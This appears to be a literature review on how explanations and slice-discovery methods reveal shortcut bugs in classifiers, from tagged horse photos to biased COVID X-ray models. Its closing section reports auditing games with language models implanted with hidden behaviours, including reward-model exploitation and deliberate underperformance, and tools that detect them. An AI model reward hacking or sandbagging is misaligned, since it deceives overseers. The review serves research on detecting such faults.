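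*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is the closest to a replication, though it mainly compares ways of repairing image classifiers. In one of its datasets, every picture of a face has a watermark, which is usually bolder if the person is smiling. Heat maps clearly show that the classifier uses the watermark. Repairs that used explanations generally worked better than those that didn't, but the study doesn't test whether people would find a watermark they hadn't been told about.

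Two other studies from 2026 try to make debugging depend less on a person already suspecting the right problem. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations for a person to check. In a test where the researchers controlled the correlations, this method revealed that a model used laughter to predict applause.

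*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns in text, written as small programs that can check every training example. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits them out of the texts to see whether the classifier's predictions change. The bugs occurred naturally in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten proposed patterns and that RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. On sentiment classification, the system found no pattern that the classifier relied on, so it doesn't always report a bug.

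The patterns the system found in MNLI included well-known biases, such as treating negative words as a sign of contradiction. Researchers had described these biases years earlier, so those descriptions may have been in the language model's training data and guided its search. The system also discards any pattern that occurs in too few examples or whose link to a label isn't statistically significant. It searched 5,000 training examples per task, and a pattern present in 0.1% of them would appear about five times.

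## Grouping and ranking predictions so that fewer need explaining

A developer who can't read thousands of explanations can have a program sort them first. The program might pick a varied sample, cluster similar explanations, or group errors that seem related, and the developer then looks at a few cases from each group. In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni described explanations of such groups as lying between local and global ones, and knew of no debugging study that had tried them. These methods help with a rare bug only if the program keeps the bug's few cases together instead of scattering them among larger groups.

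### Picking texts that cover many words

Submodular pick, published with LIME, chose the posts for the workers who deleted words from the newsgroup classifier. Each word's importance is the square root of its total attribution. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The algorithm picks the text with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of texts a person is willing to read. The resulting set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage for that number of texts.

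Because each word counts only once, common words add nothing after the first few picks, and later picks cover rarer words. Suppose a bug is triggered by a word that occurs in 0.5% of texts, 500 other words are more important, and each explanation shows ten words. If every pick covers the next ten words in order of importance, the bug appears after about 50 texts. With random texts, a person would need to read 598 for a 95% chance of seeing it. The actual number of picks could be higher because texts share words, or lower if the bug occurs in a text with several important words.

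"Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, tested the method on much more common artifacts. One simulation added ten meaningless features to product reviews, each appearing in 10% of the training examples in one category and 20% of those in the other. A simulated user, who recognized these features whenever they appeared in an explanation, had to choose the better of two classifiers. Submodular pick with LIME did best, especially when the user saw only a few examples. But if the categories are equally large, each feature is in 15% of the examples, so a random sample of ten would include any given feature about 80% of the time.

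The method also requires features that recur in the same form, as the word "posting" does across messages. A patch of one photograph has no exact counterpart in another, and the paper that introduced the method left the selection of images for future work.

### Clustering heat maps, and the tag on the horse photographs

Spectral relevance analysis avoids this problem by comparing whole heat maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

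The program first computes a heat map for every image in a category and shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images. The links form a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. If D is a diagonal table that lists how many links each map has, the program analyzes

L = D − W,

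or a rescaled version of it. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Values slightly above zero indicate groups with only a few links between them, and a sudden jump after the smallest values suggests how many groups to look at. A person then inspects those groups.

In the best-known result, on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs called PASCAL VOC 2007, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older type of classifier that summarizes small local patterns. The two recognized horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the older classifier no longer recognized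 the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labeled the car a horse.

The tag on the horse photographs is a natural artifact that had gone unnoticed for years in a widely used benchmark, but it isn't rare. A random sample of 14 horse photographs has a 95% chance of including at least one with the tag. The researchers had already found it by looking at individual heat maps, and it was visible even in the average heat map for horses. The clustering then found it without help, separating the horse photographs into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures. The tag formed two groups because the heat maps record position. An artifact whose position varies between pictures could split into many groups, each too small to notice.

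The same paper has a better example of a discovery. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded other images by repeating the pixels at their edges. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. People had looked through heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing this, but the eigenvalues from the clustering showed unusually distinct groups for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. Every picture that wasn't square had padding, so this bug was probably common too.

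The number of links per image, k, limits how small a rare bug's group can be. With 1,000 images in a category, k is about seven, so a group needs at least eight members, or 0.8% of the category, before all their links can stay inside it. Links that lead outside also matter more in a small group. Five of them make up 7% of the members' links in a group of ten, but less than 0.4% in a group of 200. A bug with ten cases will therefore form a separate group only if its heat maps are very similar to each other and unlike all the rest.

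The method doesn't depend on errors, so it can separate predictions that are right for different reasons, which an error-driven search can't do. But someone still has to decide which categories to examine. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scores how cleanly the heat maps in a category separate into groups, and uses the scores to look for suspicious categories among the 1,000 in the ImageNet collection. In a test with colored handwritten digits, the heat maps split clearly when a model had learned a planted artifact.

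### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar inputs, called slices or blindspots, on which a model does unusually badly. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) do this in three steps. They first use CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to convert each image into a list of numbers that places it near similar images and near text that describes it. They then fit 25 clusters to the images. The fit maximizes the probability of the data, where the probability of one example is the sum over all clusters j of

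P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

Here z is the image's list of numbers, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. A larger γ makes the clusters depend more on the type of error and less on similarity, and the researchers set γ to 10. Domino returns the clusters in which predictions differ most from the correct labels. Finally, it subtracts the category's average position from each cluster's average position and looks for the phrase that best matches the difference.

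The researchers built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known slice on which the model did worse. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Only 202 of the tests used rare slices, which made up 1% to 10% of a category, and performance was generally lowest on these. For rare slices in photographs, Domino's top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% of cases, and its top ten included one of these in 57%.

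Most of the tests (706) used slices caused by a correlation between the label and another attribute, the kind of bug at the center of this debate. A much simpler baseline, which used only a confusion matrix to sort predictions by correct and predicted label and did no clustering, often did better on these tests. When a model relies strongly on an artifact, a list of its false positives may be enough to reveal the problem.

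Domino can easily miss a small slice. For a task with two categories, about half of its 25 clusters initially contain errors. If a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, these clusters will average about 40 errors each, so the errors from a bug that causes only ten will probably share a cluster with unrelated ones. Ten images are also too few to estimate a cluster's position reliably, because Domino describes it with up to 256 averages and variances. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Spotlight, an earlier method, with its recommended minimum group size of 2% of the data. In a set of 10,000 images, a bug affecting ten could make up at most 5% of such a group.

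### How many blindspots the methods find

A fair test of these methods needs a model whose blindspots are all known. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained networks to detect squares in generated pictures of simple shapes, but deliberately mislabeled every training picture that had a particular combination of features, such as a small blue square with a striped circle. The networks were almost always wrong on pictures with that combination and about 99% accurate on the rest.

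Each method could return ten groups. A group matched a blindspot if at least 80% of the group lay inside it, and a blindspot counted as found if its matching groups together covered at least 80% of it. The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. Their own method, PlaneSpot, clusters images on a two-dimensional map of the network's internal activity. The table shows the average share of blindspots found in 100 tests with shapes and 65 with photographs, and the share of returned groups that matched no real blindspot. The share of unmatched groups isn't available for photographs because the models could have other, unknown blindspots.

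| Method | Found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

On photographs, even the best method missed about half of the blindspots, although the researchers had planted them and used more lenient thresholds. All four methods were worse at finding narrow, rare blindspots (such as elephants with people) than broader, more common ones (such as all zebras), except for Spotlight on shapes. The methods also did worse when a model had several blindspots, and many of their failures came from merging two or more blindspots into one group.

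Two values of Spotlight's minimum group size gave nearly the same average results but differed in how well they found broad and narrow blindspots. A developer looking for an unknown bug would have to choose a value before knowing how large the bug is. Ranking can also place a small group that is always wrong below a larger group that is mostly right. PlaneSpot orders its groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a group of ten images that are all wrong scores 10, while a group of 200 with 60 errors scores 18.

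Plumb and colleagues also looked at two-dimensional maps of several standard datasets. Some known blindspots were visible, but often as small clusters or odd shapes that an ordinary clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return, so they suggest letting a person draw the groups. Their main experiments compare the methods only with each other, so the results don't show how well a person would do with an ungrouped list of errors.

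### What people conclude from a group of errors

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and planted no bugs, so all its errors were natural. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline. The baseline drew images at random from the network's errors. For each group, the students described a kind of photograph on which they thought the network did badly, without knowing which method had produced the group.

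The researchers then checked these descriptions on other photographs that matched them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

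Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. This can happen because the methods select errors. If a network recognizes 90% of zebras with people, a method could return only the other 10%, and a student who saw them would think the network always failed on such pictures. The students also often disagreed, and all three who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

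This is the best evidence that grouping errors helps people find natural faults, but we can learn little from it about rare ones. Johnson and colleagues had to leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs, which probably removed many of the rarest groups. The students also saw no attributions, so they could learn which kinds of picture the network got wrong, such as broccoli on pizza, but not which part of the picture caused the error.

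### Language models that propose groups, and tests of the proposals

Newer systems give more of this work to language models. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller vision-language model to form hypotheses about errors in tasks such as object detection. These systems are usually scored by the share of their top k examples that belong to a known slice, so if k is ten, a method can score perfectly by finding ten examples of a slice that has hundreds. *GH-ESD* explains that the share of a slice recovered is harder to measure, because a method may reasonably split one slice in two or merge it with another.

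Another approach still relies on a person but needs fewer labels from them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm selects errors that may belong together, and an annotator confirms whether they form a slice, meaning a group that shares a pattern. In tests on detecting toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy on several slices with only 2% to 10% of the available slice-membership labels. People had defined those slices beforehand, so the method reduces the labeling needed to trace a known slice but may not make an unexpected one easier to notice.

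As programs propose more groups, more of them will look bad by chance. To address this, *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) selects patterns on one half of the data and checks them on the other. It sets the selection threshold by shuffling each property's labels among the examples and measuring how large a difference in error rates arises by chance. The paper tests Claude Haiku 4.5 on two public benchmarks. On one, LongBench v2, the model got about half of 115 questions wrong, and a standard search program found a group with a 93% error rate. None of the 41 properties tested on LongBench v2 passed the paper's check, and neither did any of the seven tested on the other benchmark.

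The model may still have had systematic faults. In simulations with samples of these sizes, the check confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of runs, even though half of the examples had the property. For LongBench v2, the difference had to reach about 46 points before the check confirmed it in 80% of simulations. A rare property would be even harder to confirm, since one that affects 1% of 115 questions would appear about once. Repantis and colleagues exclude very small groups from their tests and say that their simulations don't cover rare slices. A program can propose a rare bug from one or two cases, but somebody must then collect or generate more cases to find out whether the bug is real.

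### From a correct description to a better model

None of these studies shows that people who see groups of errors repair a model better than people who see a plain list. Johnson and colleagues checked the descriptions but did not go on to test repair. *GH-ESD* tests model repair, but compares its method only with other automatic methods.

The missing experiment would give two sets of people the same faulty model and the same amount of time, but group the errors for only one set. People given grouped errors might do better even if they never learned the cause, because a developer who knows that a network misses broccoli on pizza can collect more such pictures. The researchers would also have to measure accuracy on groups that nobody worked on, because Plumb and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which fixing one blindspot often made a model worse on others.

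## Bugs found in real datasets, and what practitioners miss

The tag on the horse photographs was a natural bug, but recognizing horses was a low-stakes task. People have also found natural bugs in models for medicine and factory inspection, where mistakes are more serious. These cases differ in how the bug was found, how many inputs it affected, and whether ordinary data cleaning would have removed it.

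### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared models that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). But the project also tested a system that learned readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

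The rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

No cleaning step would have caught this, because the records were accurate. Test accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the test data had the same pattern. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) even calls such a pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the usual care. But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would fare without that care. Someone has to understand both the medicine and the intended use to see that the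 rule is dangerous.

Nobody explained the neural networks themselves. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same data, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might also have learned to rate pregnant women as low risk if those women had received aggressive treatment.

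Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where y records whether the patient died, β₀ is a constant, and g converts the probability of death into a score that the terms can add up to. Each fⱼ is a curve for one of 46 features, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for one of ten pairs of features. A doctor can look through all 56 graphs. The model was slightly better than logistic regression and random forests at ranking patients by risk.

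The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data can't supply the right value, because they include few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment. Wheezing is also one of the 46 features, and its graph may contain some of the same information.

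This kind of global explanation avoids the dilution that hides rare words in an average. The asthma graph shows the full effect of asthma on a patient's score, whether 10% of patients have it or 0.5%. If a condition is rare, the estimate of its effect is less certain but no smaller. But the approach requires few enough features to inspect, each with a meaning that a doctor can judge.

The same graphs also revealed that heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of the patients, which a routine data check could have found. The dataset used zero for values that were normal or that nobody had measured.

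### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A model could therefore classify every image correctly by using any consistent difference between the two sources.

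The problem first showed up in an ordinary test, where the model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. DeGrave and colleagues then used explanations to find out what the model had relied on. Heat maps often highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between sources. The maps also highlighted arrows, image edges and the shoulders.

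A second kind of explanation came from generative adversarial networks, which learned to turn COVID-negative X-rays into convincing COVID-positive ones and back. The networks changed the lungs in ways that match real signs of COVID-19, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

Heat maps can highlight a marker that a model ignores, as the experiments with planted hospital tags showed. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited images to check whether the markers affected predictions. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

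Blanking out letters and arrows would have removed part of the problem, but differences in patient positioning would have remained. Cropping to the lungs may not be enough either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used a model that first isolated the lungs. They still found signs of dataset bias, even though its heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. Even when DeGrave and colleagues took both kinds of X-ray from the same Spanish region, their model did much worse on outside images.

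The outside test was enough to show that something was wrong, so explanations mainly helped to identify the cause. They could matter more when a shortcut also works on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. A model that used either to predict COVID-19 could pass the outside test for the wrong reason.

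Once people know about such faults, they can look for them without explaining a disease model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one image property, which someone has to think of first. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled.

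### Faults in models trained without labels

A flaw can spread further when it is in a general-purpose model that many classifiers build on. Such models often use unlabelled data to learn which inputs are alike, and other developers then train classifiers on top of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for flaws in the underlying models.

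One of their tests combined the same two collections of X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues had used. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images with captions, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but only 75.2% on test images from the smaller, more varied collection. It wrongly flagged ten of the 25 negative X-rays from that collection (40%), though with so few images the true rate could be quite different.

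To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that explains why a model considers two images similar by scoring pairs of patches, one from each image. They found that PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-positive X-rays partly because both images had text written on them. The method didn't require knowing where an X-ray came from. A developer who knew could have found the weakness, but not its cause, by comparing accuracy between the two sources.

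CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, also relied on text. It associated a logo in the corner of pictures with garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every test picture lowered a truck classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. After the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with the logo returned to 85.0%.

The other main case was less visible. D2Neighbors, a simple method for factory inspection, compares a picture of a product with pictures of good ones and flags large differences. It worked well on five types of product. Explanations that separated coarse patterns from fine ones showed that much of the unexplained score came from fine pixel noise, including in the background. When the researchers switched to a better program for shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects the method missed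 rose from 4% to 26%.

Blurring the images before analysis fixed the problem, raising F1 under the new conditions from 0.80 to 0.93. A developer who routinely blurred images during preprocessing could have avoided the failure without seeing an explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to how the models learn than to the data. Deleting text from one hospital's X-rays could help one classifier, but it wouldn't change the underlying model that other classifiers use.

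None of these faults was rare in the inputs that mattered. Pixel noise affects every picture, and text was common among the COVID-positive X-rays.

### Colored patches on skin images

Some photographs of skin lesions have a colored patch beside the lesion. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used a collection in which about half of the 19,372 benign images had patches and none of the 2,282 cancerous ones did. Anyone who looked at ten random images would almost certainly see a patch, but they might not notice that patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Heat maps showed that an ordinary network used the patches as evidence that a lesion was benign.

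The researchers repaired the network by changing what it tried to minimize during training:

total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error.

The explanation error measures how much importance the network gives to the patch, which should be zero, and λ sets the weight of this error. A program divided each image into segments and picked out those whose color differed from typical skin, so nobody had to mark the patches by hand.

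A developer could use the same program to clean the data. Rieger and colleagues tested this by leaving out every training image with a patch. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three runs. CDEP is their method, and RRR is an earlier penalty based on gradients.

| Training method | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Patched training images removed | 0.59 | 0.58 |
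| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| RRR | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Cleaning therefore achieved more than half of the improvement on images without patches, even though it discarded about half of the benign training images. The remaining advantage of 0.02 is small for an average of three runs. The field has few preprocessing baselines, and this one supports the criticism that simple cleaning can produce much of the improvement.

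The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a cancerous lesion with a patch beside it. The collection had no such images, so the scores don't measure how often the network would classify these lesions as benign, before or after the repair.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) covers both finding and correcting such faults. The researchers clustered the internal activity behind a network's predictions on 25,331 skin images. The method relies on experts to judge whether an unusual cluster is a fault or legitimate reasoning that the network seldom uses. The clusters revealed band-aids in one class of benign lesions and rulers beside melanomas. Clustering ordinary heat maps spread the ruler images across different clusters, because a ruler can appear anywhere in a picture. On other medical data, the methods revealed pacemakers in X-rays of people with enlarged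 hearts and tubes in pictures of healthy digestive tracts.

Researchers already knew about many of these artifacts, so the results mostly show that the methods can rediscover them. A search for unusual behavior can also miss a fault that is too common. When Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart recordings in one category, the affected recordings formed a normal-looking cluster.

After someone finds a few affected images, the next step is to find the rest. The method computes a direction h in the network's internal activity that separates images with the artifact from those without it, and gives every image x the score

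s = h · a(x),

where a(x) is the network's activity for that image. People then check the images with the highest scores. This ranked images with rulers and pacemakers well above most others, and turned up some that earlier annotators had missed. It could greatly reduce the reading needed to measure a rare bug, but it needs some examples to start from.

Pahde and colleagues measured how the repairs affected accuracy using artifacts they had inserted themselves, so that they could also add them to test images from every category. One repair, which requires no retraining, subtracts activity along the direction h only when an image seems to contain the artifact. The table shows its effect on the accuracy of a ResNet50 network.

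| Inserted artifact | Training images affected | Clean test images, before and after | Artifact in every test image, before | Artifact in every test image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, as from a microscope | 20% of melanomas | 87%, 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Timestamp | 10% of images showing disease | 97%, 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Extra brightness | 10% of enlarged hearts | 81%, 81% | 42% | 76% |

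Results on clean images showed neither the bug nor its repair, so a good overall score can hide both. The third criticism, that feedback adds little to a good model, does not hold here if we measure accuracy on affected inputs. But the repair left a 27-point gap for the black circle. A version of the repair that subtracted the direction from every image also greatly reduced another network's accuracy on clean X-rays, probably because it removed useful information too.

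No single study in this line of work follows a natural artifact from its unexpected discovery to a repair whose effect is measured on the patients at risk.

### Why case reports can't give a failure rate

These cases show that explanations sometimes expose serious, naturally occurring faults, including one that cleaning the data could not have removed. They can't show how often explanations fail, because undiscovered bugs go unreported. The published cases could look the same whether explanations had exposed ten bugs out of 20 or ten out of 2,000. Caruana (2017) raised this problem about the asthma rule, asking what other bad patterns the readable system had failed to reveal.

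The published bugs are also likely to be the ones that are easy to find. Suppose developers look at 30 random explanations for each of many models. Half of the models have a bug that affects 20% of inputs, and the other half have one that affects 0.1%. The developers will almost always see the common bug, but will see the rare one only 3% of the time. If they recognize and publish every bug they see, about 97% of the published bugs will be common. So the shortage of rare bugs in the literature is what we would expect if developers who use explanations often miss them, and it doesn't show that rare bugs are unimportant.

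Examining every model in a set, whether or not it looks suspicious, gives a better idea of how widespread faults are. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the pixels highlighted by explanations with the marked location of each defect, and found that every anomaly detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reason. This method still counts only faults that the explanations could reveal.

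Two teams can also estimate how many bugs they missed by searching the same model independently. If each finds ten bugs and five are the same, a standard method for counting wildlife gives an estimated total of 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, so each team missed about half. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious bugs. A more direct method is to give professionals a model with known faults and count how many they notice.

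### Data scientists and six common problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what went wrong in their daily work. They then built those problems into a dataset of American census records. Eleven other data scientists explored models that used this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a readable model made of curves, like the one for pneumonia but without pairs of features, and five used SHAP with a more complex model.

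| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 30-hour bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked if a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 |
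| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. This overstates how much the tools helped, because the last two problems were mostly matters of judgment that an experienced person could recognize from the question alone. For the four faults in the data, participants noticed 11 out of a possible 44, or a quarter, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature by name and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

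The age fault is the closest to a rare bug, since it altered fewer than 10% of the records. It produced a visible spike at age 38 in the explanation, but most participants accepted this as a fact about income. One admitted not knowing the reason for the spike and concluded that it "makes sense". Participants were also confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

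A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience found similar overconfidence. The researchers showed about half of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for use. Only 18% of all respondents rated the model's readiness as low. More experienced respondents tended to be more cautious.

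Neither part of the study had a group without explanations for comparison, so the study can't show whether the tools helped. Chen, Johnson and colleagues made that comparison for the age fault in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They trained a program to decide whether a dataset contained the fault, using the information that a person would receive. They then gave the same task to 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each kind of information. The workers saw 1,000 records at a time, plotted together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

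| Information | Program, 10 records | Program, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84.0 | 100 | 67.4 |
| Readable model's curves | 87.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| LIME | 56.9 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Predictions only | 57.4 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

People who saw SHAP explanations were right 27 percentage points more often than people who saw only predictions, a statistically significant difference. LIME gave no such benefit, so success depends on the explanation method. The number of records also mattered. Even a program built for the task made many mistakes with ten records, which fits the argument that a few local explanations can easily miss an uncommon fault.

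But the workers had practiced on 15 examples with feedback, so they already knew what fault to look for. The SHAP values contained enough information for a perfect score, but the workers still got about a third of the answers wrong. The study also didn't compare the explanations with a plain chart of ages, which might have shown the spike at 38 without any model or explanation.

### Clinicians and a biased model

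Most studies of explanations for clinicians test whether the explanations improve diagnosis, not whether they reveal a faulty model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for instance, used only cases where the advice was correct. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

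In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in every patient aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

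Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. Sound predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points alone and by 4.4 points with heat maps.

The bias affected every patient of the relevant kind, so rarity can't explain why so many clinicians followed it. But each clinician saw only a few cases, one at a time, and had to make a diagnosis rather than audit the model. The explanations gave them little protection. A developer who compared many elderly patients might have noticed the pattern, with or without heat maps.

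## Language models with deliberately implanted behaviors

Researchers also plant known faults in large language models and count how often investigators notice them. The fault is usually a behavior, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests, because a chatbot can behave this way without scoring worse on any accuracy test. Researchers call a model with an implanted behavior a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

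### The auditing game

In an auditing game, investigators try to name a model's hidden behavior without knowing what it is. To test a tool, researchers compare investigators who have it with investigators who don't. The difference is the tool's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

Many of the heat-map studies lacked this comparison. But an auditing game tests only whether investigators can find a fault. They win by describing the behavior correctly, and nobody has to remove it, so these games provide no evidence about whether feedback improves a model.

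Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game in 2025 in which teams of people investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the program that scores a model's replies during training. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams discovered this objective. The teams used several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much each technique contributed. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

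People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the implanted behavior, so newer games use AI agents as investigators. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found seven of ten implanted behaviors.

### Two ways to read a model's activity

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Investigators can read these activations with sparse autoencoders, which SHIFT used to break a model's activity into recognizable features. Each feature has a short label based on the texts that activate it, and investigators check the labels of the most active features for anything odd.

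An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activations along with a written question. They insert each activation v at a placeholder in the question, where the oracle's own activation is h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The fraction scales v to length one, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as h. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next. In one test, the models under investigation gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals.

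Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the main problems. An oracle may also just reconstruct the model's input text, which the investigator could have read directly. Repeating the question helps filter out wrong answers. On a secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer.

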